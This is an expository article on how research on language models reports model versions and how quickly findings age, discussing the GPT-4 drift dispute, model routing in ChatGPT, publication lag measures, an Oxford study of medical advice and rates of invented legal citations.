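Only 36 of 3,052 papers in the larger audit, or 1.2%, gave every setting that applied to their main model. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, and it was zero among 705 papers on education. Medical researchers stated the test date in 28% of their papers, and coding researchers did so in 5%. The language model that read the papers may have missed some details, but Ko and colleagues found similar gaps in selective journals.

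The 96.9% figure for model version depends on what counts as a version. Iacono accepted only a dated snapshot or something equally specific, and found one in 7 of 40 publications. He chose those 40 for variety, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) used 761 records from an earlier review, which listed only an unspecified version of ChatGPT for 210 of them. Some of the original articles may give more detail than the review copied, so they are worth checking. Several reporting checklists now include most of the seven details.

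### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of a system that changed under one name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by sending the same questions to each. Despite the title, the researchers used dated snapshots that OpenAI offered to programmers, not the ChatGPT app.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 identified prime numbers with 97.6% accuracy in March and 2.4% in June. The result spread quickly. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called it "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was getting answers wrong, and quoted Zou as saying that the chatbot had stopped showing its reasoning "for reasons that are not clear".

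The final version covers more tasks and adds composite numbers to the prime test. These are its results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Right answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Right answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive or dangerous questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
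| Programming | Code that worked exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming, stray text removed | Code that worked | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that require several sources | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Right answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. It got better at the prime test, and its direct answers to sensitive questions rose from 2% to 8%. Reporting both models' results under the name "ChatGPT" would have hidden this difference.

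Within weeks, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to how people were reading the first version. They pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". Neither did the divisions, and in one answer the March version listed the possible factors and, without checking them, stated that none worked.

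They also objected to the programming score. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which help in a chat window but stop the code from running when a program submits it unedited. They argued more broadly that a model gains most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat, and that later fine-tuning changes how it behaves. A drop in a score may then mean that a given prompt no longer brings out an ability that another prompt still would.

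The final version supports them on programming, since the June GPT-4 solved more problems than the March one once the stray text was removed. Formatting also explains part of the apparent gain on questions that require several sources, because in March GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read. In another test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the first letter.

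The two sides are harder to reconcile on prime numbers. If half the numbers in the final test were composite, a model that always answered "composite" would score about 50%. The June version scored 51.1%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it answered that way. But a March version that almost always answered "prime" would also have scored about 50%, and the actual March score was 84.0%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Most composite numbers have such a factor, and the March version may well have recognized many of them. If so, it was better than the June version on an ordinary mix of numbers, and both were guessing on numbers without small factors.

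The happy number test is better evidence of what changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the March version's score from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June version's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. The June version scored slightly higher without the request, so the main change was that the request no longer helped much. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change in their own test, where the June version often answered yes or no without any reasoning.

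Chen, Zaharia and Zou were therefore right that a service can change substantially in three months while its name stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and added that such a change can break a product built on the old behavior even if the model has lost no ability. They were right that the scores were no evidence of lost ability in general, though some abilities may have been lost. The medical exam score fell by about four points, and nobody in this dispute showed whether a better prompt would have restored it. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not accusing OpenAI of making the model worse on purpose.

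This argument was possible because the researchers had named dated snapshots and made their experiments easy to repeat. They had also measured ordinary variation. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June, which would mean little if its answers varied that much between runs of the same snapshot. When the researchers ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

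### Variation in a fixed snapshot

Researchers usually do repeated runs in one sitting, assuming that a fixed snapshot behaves the same at any hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested that assumption in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent one multiple-choice physics question to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.632 and did not drift over the three months.

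Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which separates a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves, with periods from about nine hours to about a week, were statistically significant. Together these accounted for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The highest and lowest points of the combined pattern were 0.139 apart, or about 14% of the scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model, but they did not test this. They suggest repeating the experiment on a model that researchers run on their own machines, where other people's requests can't interfere.

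The rhythm is less certain than these figures suggest. The analysis tested almost 90 frequencies separately, each at a 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten answers a standard deviation of about 0.082 (0.26 divided by the square root of ten). The published figures imply about 0.083, but a rhythm that made up a fifth of the variance should have raised the standard deviation to about 0.09.

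One question and one model are not enough to establish whether language models' answers follow a daily rhythm. In a small study, chance is a bigger problem than the time of day, since ten answers to this question have a 95% margin of error of about 0.16 either way, more than the whole reported swing. In a study with thousands of answers, the margin is much smaller, and a real daily rhythm could bias the result. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the requests evenly over at least a week, which takes little effort when a program sends them.

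### Several models behind one name

ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a program that chose a model based on the type and difficulty of each request, whether it needed tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". Users who reached the usage limit got smaller versions of the models. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models, so the same question could go to a different model a month later even if none of the models had changed.

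A researcher who pasted 200 tax questions into ChatGPT in one afternoon might have tested a fast model on the easy ones, a reasoning model on the hard ones, and a smaller model on the rest after reaching the usage limit. The failure rate would fairly describe the service that afternoon, but it couldn't be attributed to any one model.

Routing rules also change. OpenAI ended automatic model switching for users on the free and cheapest paid plans, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to a release note of 11 December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. After the change, the date and plan identified the model these users got more reliably than they had in the autumn.

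By late 2026, the model that answered also depended on which part of the product was used. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from 9 September the voice feature could pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan and settings. In October OpenAI warned that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort as a default in the Work section, while others saw GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Terra was not available in the ordinary chat section, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026). Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that ChatGPT Dots, an agent feature, can use several models for one job.

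Safety tests are especially prone to this problem. Iacono notes that when a request triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could pass it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers testing how Fable 5 responded to dangerous requests may therefore have recorded some answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

### When a paper names only "ChatGPT"

Dates can narrow down the model behind an unspecified "ChatGPT", though seldom to a single snapshot.

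1. Search the whole paper for a model name, including the appendix, the screenshots and any published data. Gringras and Salahshoor had full texts for 563 papers whose main model they had recorded only as "ChatGPT", and 189 of those texts named an identifiable OpenAI model.

2. Find the earliest and latest possible test dates. If the researchers don't state when they tested, the latest date is usually the day the journal received the manuscript, which many journals print, or the day a preprint first appeared. This can fail when researchers add a model during revision, and Gabashvili set aside articles whose newest model came out after the journal had received them. The earliest date is ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, or later if the test questions are newer than that.

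3. List what ChatGPT offered between those dates, using the table below. The user's plan narrows the list further, if the paper gives it.

| Test date | What "ChatGPT" could mean |
|---|---|
| Before 14 March 2023 | A GPT-3.5 model |
| 14 March 2023 to 12 May 2024 | GPT-3.5, or GPT-4 for paying users |
| 13 May 2024 to 6 August 2025 | GPT-4o, an older model, or a newer one that the user selected |
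| 7 August to 10 December 2025 | Any of several GPT-5 models, often chosen by the router |
| From 11 December 2025 | An Instant model by default on the free and cheapest paid plans, starting with GPT-5.2 Instant; a selected or routed model on others |
| From 8 October 2026 | Possibly GPT-6, which Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported was rolling out to every plan |

4. Keep every model that remains on the list. It is tempting to pick the newest, but Gringras and Salahshoor checked 75 papers with test dates after GPT-4o's release and found that this guess was too new for 46 of them. The researchers had used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo in 37 cases and GPT-3.5 in nine. Assuming the oldest model is no safer. When Gringras and Salahshoor treated every unspecified ChatGPT as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, they placed the model too far behind the best available one in 119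 of 189 papers. Both checks rely on papers that name the model somewhere in the text, and the ones that never do may be different.

5. Ask the researchers for the rest. No date can reveal whether they used search or a reasoning mode, whether the app drew on earlier chats, whether a usage limit moved them to a smaller model, or how often they repeated each question. Their saved conversations may still show some of this, even if OpenAI has since retired the model.

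A journal might receive an article in August 2024 that mentions only "ChatGPT" and publish it online in January 2025. The model tested could have been GPT-4o, which had been out for three months when the manuscript arrived, but it could also have been GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, since the researchers may have run their test a year earlier. If they mention using a free account before May 2024, the model was probably GPT-3.5. It cannot have been GPT-5, which came out seven months after the article.

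## Measuring how old the evidence is

A reader who has identified the tested model, or narrowed it down to a few candidates, can work out how old the evidence is. The simplest measure is calendar age, the number of days since the model's release. Readers can also count the successors the developer has released, or estimate how much less capable the tested model is than the best publicly available one.

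These measures can give different results for the same study. In the hypothetical tax study, X was about ten months old when the article appeared. By then it could have been two models behind, if its developer had released two successors, or still the newest in its line, if there had been none. If the researchers had instead tested a cheap "X mini" released the same day as X, their model would have been the same age but further from the best available.

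| Measure | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar age | Days since release | Whether anything better has come out |
| Successors | Later models in the same line | How much better they are, and what other companies have released |
| Distance in capability | Points on a common scale | Whether the difference matters for the task in the study |

Iacono adds "system distance", which covers changes around the model, such as new search tools or routing, but did not try to count it.

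### Calendar age and successors

For journal articles, Gabashvili splits the age of the tested model into two intervals:

age at publication = age at manuscript receipt + time from receipt to publication

If model X came out on 10 January, and the journal received the tax manuscript on 20 June and published it on 15 November, X was 161 days old at receipt and 309 days old at publication. The journal took the 148 days in between. When a study tests several models, Gabashvili counts only the age of the newest, so the others are older than the figure suggests.

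Gabashvili calculated this age for 1,845 publications that compared models with one another or with a standard. A preprint and its later journal version counted as two publications. The median age was 474 days, or 15.6 months.

| Year | Publications | Median age, all (days) | Journal articles | Preprints | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 261 | 142 | 68.9% |
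| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 504 | 226 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 564 | 307 | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 | 569 | 228 | 97.0% |

Part of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so an article from mid-2023 could hardly have tested a version more than a few months old. Nearly all the publications Gabashvili included from 2023 and 2024 came from existing literature reviews, while nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches, so small differences between years mean little. The dip in 2026 is one of these, and it doesn't show that journals became more current, since the median for journal articles rose slightly. But in a quarter of the 2026 publications, the newest model was at least 1,048 days old, up from 819 days the year before.

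The median age leveled off, but the share of publications that came out after a successor's release kept rising. In 2026 it reached 97%, or 690 of the 711 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor. A successor is a later model from the same provider or line, and it does not necessarily do better on the researchers' task.

A model can stay in service after its successor is released. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers, then compared publication dates with the providers' retirement dates. Of 8,931 mentions, 2.9% were of models already retired when the paper came out. The share rises to 41.6% when models due for retirement within two years of publication are included. Some models were retired sooner, and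 a third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. When most papers come out, other researchers can still repeat the test on the original model, but often for no more than two years.

### Why faster peer review would not be enough

Gabashvili used 545 journal articles with usable receipt dates to measure how much journals contribute to the delay in publishing findings about language models. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. In 77% of the articles, more time had passed before receipt than after it.

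Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model studied for 538 of the articles, and 494 of these (92%) came out after the successor's release. For 398 of the 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the article. If journals had published all 538 articles on the day they arrived, 74% would still have appeared after a successor's release.

The calculation probably understates how much delay peer review adds, because the receipt date comes from the journal that eventually published the article. If another journal kept the manuscript for five months before rejecting it, those five months count as time before receipt. Gabashvili also had receipt dates for only about a third of the journal articles.

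The rest of the time before receipt goes into choosing a model, getting approval, running the test and writing it up, but the dates don't show how long each step took. Gabashvili found no clear difference in model age before journal processing between studies with human graders and those with automatic scoring, but could classify the grading in only 278 of 688 cases, so it remains unclear whether studies with human graders take longer.

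Models in preprints were newer than those in journal papers, even before journthe journals' own delays. Their median age was 218 days when preprints were posted, compared with 299 days when journals received manuscripts. After adjustment for the year and for how Gabashvili had found the papers, the difference was about 109 days, but it was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that also accounted for the particular model and the field. Researchers who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models.

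Publishing an article quickly after acceptance can do little to make its evidence recent. In an example from Iacono, an article went online three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

### Why the medians differ

Gabashvili reports that Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) measured publication lag in 5,343 medical papers that named a specific model. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. Among the 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's own data, the median was also 14.2 months. The agreement is reassuring, although both sets cover the medical literature and may share many papers. Gabashvili's overall median is higher, at 15.6 months, because publications from other fields tested older models.

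Iacono's median is 281 days, a little over nine months, which is 193 days shorter than Gabashvili's. Much of the gap comes from preprints, which make up 14 of Iacono's 40 records but only 8% of Gabashvili's. Iacono's preprints had a median of 56 days, and the 25 journal articles had a median of 395. Comparing only journal articles reduces the gap to about 110 days. The rest may be because Iacono chose the records by hand and for variety. With 40 records, a few different choices could change the median considerably.

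For medical research, "a little over a year" is a safe summary, but none of these medians gives the age of a particular study. Iacono found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) also measured the trend in medicine, in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for work on language models and could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

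Some increase in the lag was to be expected, since researchers who keep using the same model fall further behind as it ages. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Researchers did move to newer models, but the team estimated that this offset only 56% of the aging.

Both the level and the trend depend on how the team treated vague model names. It put papers that named only "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5 and counted that family as discontinued, but a 2025 paper that names only "ChatGPT" may well have tested GPT-4o. The family accounts for 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters, so the medical literature probably looks older in this analysis than it is.

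The same problem affects the team's most striking result, which concerns randomized trials. Researchers in these trials assign people by chance to use a model or not, and doctors usually trust the results more than those from other designs. The median trial used a model that was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model. They found that 62% of trials named a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving releases, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. The team concludes that the length of trials is not the main cause, and suggests that researchers could plan trials to allow a switch to a newer model.

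That suggestion is sensible, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. Only 22 trials named a family that was still receiving releases. More importantly, the team dated each study by the latest release in its named family available at publication. A trial that started with the first GPT-4 and took two years would get the date of a later GPT-4 release, which hides how long the trial took. A trial that started in early 2023 also had little choice but to use a family that has since been discontinued. Slow trials may therefore be a larger part of the problem than the team believes.

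### Distance from the best available model

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how much better the newer models are, which counts of days and successors don't show. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

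Comparing two known models gives a sense of how large a point on this scale is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company, scores 149.9, which is 7.9 points higher. A point has no everyday meaning and is not a percentage of correct answers.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the score of the best model available to the public when the researchers ran their test and subtracted the score of the model they used:

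gap = score of the best public model at the test date − score of the tested model

A tested model can lag behind the best model available at the time because it is old or because it is a weaker version of a current model, as when researchers tested GPT-4o mini although GPT-4o was available. This gap is measured at the test date, so it leaves out progress made while the researchers wrote up and published their work. To know how far behind the tested model is today, a reader has to add the progress made since the test.

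Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between the two Claude models, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. But most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, less than half the distance between the two Claude models.

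There are two plausible reasons for this difference. The estimated dates may be too late on average. If researchers tested GPT-4 in May 2023 and the estimate puts the test in May 2024, the calculation compares GPT-4 with models that did not exist at the time of the test. Or researchers who record the date may be more careful and choose better models, in which case the larger figure could be roughly right for researchers who don't record it. The two medians alone aren't enough to tell how much each reason contributes.

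The 10.45 figure depends heavily on other estimates, so it is not a reliable measure of how far behind the typical researcher was on the day of the test. The yearly growth may share this weakness. The direction of the gap is much more certain, since the gap remains when Gringras and Salahshoor leave out all estimated dates. Anyone who cites the 10.45 should also give the 3.52.

The index also measures general ability, so a ten-point gap could mean a great deal for a hard programming task and nothing for a task that both models do perfectly. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on better models, and they note that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier.

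### How long researchers keep using a model

Another measure of a model's age is whether researchers still use it. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. A program sorted the citations, counting a paper as using a model only if the model helped produce its results, for instance by classifying documents. Passing mentions and help with writing did not count.

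For most models, use rose after release, peaked and then fell. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as how long its yearly use stayed at or above half its peak. For each year later a model was released, its time to peak was 27% shorter and its lifespan 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan about 46% as long (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77). Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half.

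The most recent models are the hardest to judge. Because the data end in 2025, a model from 2023 can only have an early peak, and Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. This makes recent models' lifespans look shorter than they will turn out to be. But when Trišović required a longer observation period, the shortening of lifespans weakened only slightly, so the cutoff probably doesn't explain all of it.

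Trišović measured how long researchers use a model, which is separate from how long findings about it stay informative. Researchers may abandon a model because a cheaper one came out, the provider switched it off, or their colleagues now expect to see a newer model in the methods section. None of these reasons makes the earlier results wrong. A model can also remain popular long after a finding about its successor would be more useful to readers.

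### The Oxford study of medical advice

The Oxford health study that Kevin Roose criticized is a good case for applying these measures, because it was careful, received wide attention and was published long after its tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults for the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

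The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

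The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of the suggestions were correct, so choosing among them was not easy.

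OpenAI released GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, on 13 May 2024. The article gives the dates of testing, receipt and acceptance, and its PubMed record gives the date it went online.

| Date | Event | Age of GPT-4o in days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2024 | Testing begins | 100 |
| 14 October 2024 | Testing ends | 154 |
| 4 May 2025 | *Nature Medicine* receives the manuscript | 356 |
| 22 October 2025 | The journal accepts it | 527 |
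| 9 February 2026 | The article goes online | 637 |

By Gabashvili's formula, the model age at publication is 356 + 281 = 637 days, or about 21 months. That is 68 days more than the median for journal articles in 2026. The journal accounted for 281 of the 637 days, about twice the usual time, so faster publication would have reduced the age more here than it would for most articles. But Bean and colleagues had made a manuscript public in April 2025, so readers did not have to wait for the journal.

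By the time the journal received the manuscript, all three models had successors in OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A. When testing began, however, GPT-4o was among the strongest public models, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only while the study was under way. Most of the capability gap between the tested models and the newest ones developed after the researchers had finished testing.

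Roose objected, according to Axios, that these models were out of date. This is a fair criticism of how others presented the result. A press release published by Nature Asia (2026) reported the conclusion that "current LLMs" were not ready for direct patient care, whereas the article limits this conclusion to the models tested. The researchers' own group at Oxford published a page announcing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". A test carried out in autumn 2024 did not support the words "current" or "still" in February 2026.

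It is less fair to the article itself. Bean and colleagues wrote that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it was unclear whether real users would benefit. Their results give some reason to doubt that they would. The models alone already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could improve that result very little. To help users identify conditions, a newer model would have to ask better questions or give clearer advice. It would have more room to improve at choosing the level of care, which the models alone got right only a little over half the time.

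Some of the conclusions are plainly about the models, such as those on GPT-4o's accuracy on the full scenarios and its inconsistency. The inconsistency was dangerous in one case, when two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain and GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A single update could improve or worsen the model's accuracy or consistency.

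The tendency to leave out important symptoms is likely to last longer because it has more to do with people, who often don't know which symptoms matter. People's difficulty in choosing among suggestions falls in between, because it depends on both what they know about medicine and how the model presents its advice. Users may also have become more skilled with chatbots since 2024.

The control group is also dated, because AI-written summaries were not yet common in search results when the researchers collected their data. A control group told to search as usual today would probably read more of them, so the study would no longer compare chatbots with quite the same kind of search.

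The conclusion about testing methods may outlast all of these. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores on medical exam questions predicted this no better. A newer model might imitate patients better, but someone would have to compare it with real people to find out.

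A new model can come out within four months, but a study's age alone isn't evidence that its result has changed. Some critics would still discard a study like Oxford's because of its age. The physician Vinay Prasad called another medical AI paper, published in June 2026, "already obsolete" because its latest tests were at least four months old. The Oxford result remains true of the people and models in the experiment. Because the three models did well alone but helped their users so little, a health regulator also has good reason to ask any company with a newer chatbot for a test with real users.

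## Judging which claims change with new models

Some conclusions of the Oxford health study depend on the tested models far more than others do. Readers can sort the conclusions of any study this way by looking at the content of each one.

### Kinds of claim

The hypothetical tax study could have produced all the claims in the next table. The last column shows how sensitive Iacono expects each kind of claim to be to new models and product changes.

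| What the claim asserts | Example | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do something | X can complete a simple tax return | High after a major successor or a large change in the test setup |
| Models cannot do something | Language models cannot handle foreign income | The same |
| An error rate | X gets 30% of tax questions wrong | The same |
| A ranking | X makes fewer tax errors than its rivals | The same |
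| How a product behaves | Helper refuses to discuss tax avoidance | High when the product, access route or company policy changes |
| A mechanism or error pattern | X goes wrong when a question involves two tax years | Variable, since the pattern may persist when the score changes |
| An effect on people or institutions | People accept X's confident wrong answers | Often lower, but the model still matters |

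Iacono offers these ratings as an untested proposal and leaves open whether two reviewers would sort the same claims the same way. They might disagree about a claim like "X gets foreign income wrong", which could describe an error rate or a pattern, or mean that X cannot do the task at all. A reader may have to look at the data to find out which.

The high rating for error rates and abilities has some support in OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which Iacono cites. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. OpenAI had also changed the software around the models, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain.

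### Why "can" lasts longer than "cannot"

Iacono rates "can" and "cannot" claims the same, but the two need very different evidence. If X completes a difficult tax return once, and the researchers have ruled out a lucky guess or a memorized answer, they have proved that X can do it, and no later release changes that. They haven't proved that X does it reliably, or that Helper will still do it after the company switches models.

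The claim "X cannot complete this return" covers every possible prompt, tool and number of attempts, so a series of failures is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If X succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts. This limit applies only to the setup the researchers used, and a better prompt or a calculator might raise the rate. The claim "Language models cannot complete this return" is broader because it also covers every other model, including future ones.

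*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) makes a claim in its title that new models could make false. The researchers asked three models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to reason step by step on some of the tests. This did not improve the results overall, and they concluded that the quality of the prompt made little difference. Trying one alternative way of prompting is not enough to support that conclusion. The title may have been true of the models available in May 2023, but it gives no date, so people can keep citing it about later models.

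A finding that a model cannot do something stays informative longer when the obstacle lies outside the model. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and had models with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found every citation to a nonexistent case but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model run in different software, found 3.6% of the wrong page references. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same research, gives a lower figure for GPT-5, 18.2%, and explains that free legal databases often lack the official page numbers. A newer model that uses the same databases will probably have the same trouble, while GPT-5 might do much better with a commercial one.

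### Invented legal citations

In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer submitted a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. To find out how common such errors were, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, took random samples of cases from three levels of the US federal courts. They asked models questions such as which court had decided a case, who had written the opinion, and whether the court had upheld the earlier decision. They then checked the answers against legal databases and counted false ones as hallucinations. In the January 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time, with Google's PaLM 2 in between.

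The journal version, published in June 2024, gives a different range because Dahl and colleagues had added GPT-4, which hallucinated 58% of the time. Any report or official guidance that cites "69% to 88%" is therefore using the preprint's figures. Those figures were described too broadly from the start. In January, Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary by the researchers themselves, presented them as the rates for "state-of-the-art language models", although GPT-4 had been available to paying users for ten months.

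Even the 58% is an average over very different questions. When GPT-4 had seen three sample answers, it never named the wrong court for a Supreme Court case, which is easy because the citation identifies the court. It named the wrong one for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. Sample answers could also greatly change the rate. When asked for a quotation from an appeals court case, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 0% of the time without them and 100% of the time with them. It probably refused to answer without them, since Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as no hallucination, although they report that refusals were rare overall.

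Liu and colleagues tested a situation closer to the Manhattan lawyer's. They collected real court filings that contained invented citations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases.

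The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. A writer could use these data to argue that newer models are better or worse, depending on which older model they chose for comparison.

The two studies can't be combined to show a decline from 69% in early 2024 to 6.57%, for the reasons given in the next table.

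| | Dahl and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about a given case | Draft a legal document that cites cases |
| Who chose the cases | The researchers, at random | The model |
| What counted as a hallucination | A wrong answer of any kind, such as the wrong judge | A case that does not exist, or a real citation under another case's name |
| What the percentage is a share of | Answers | Citations |
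| Rate for GPT-3.5 | 69% | About 25% |
| Lowest rate | 58% (GPT-4) | 1.23% (GPT-4o) |

Both teams tested GPT-3.5, and their rates are 44 percentage points apart. They may have used different builds, but the difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. A model drafting a document can stick to famous cases, and half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times. A random sample includes many cases that are rarely cited. Liu and colleagues also counted only the most obvious errors, so citing a real case for something the court never held did not raise their rate. Treating the two results as a trend would therefore show a steep improvement even if no model had changed.

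The prompt also affects the academic references that models give. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models from seven companies, found that the share of invented references depended heavily on the time frame in the prompt. No model gave formal references unless the researchers asked for them.

Liu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so their results can be compared across models. The rates themselves are less certain. All the prompts came from filings in which an AI tool had already failed, so ordinary legal drafting might produce fewer inventions. Bowman saw a more severe form of this problem in test sets built from a model's own mistakes. Results may also differ between lawyers who pay for a stronger model and people on the free plan.

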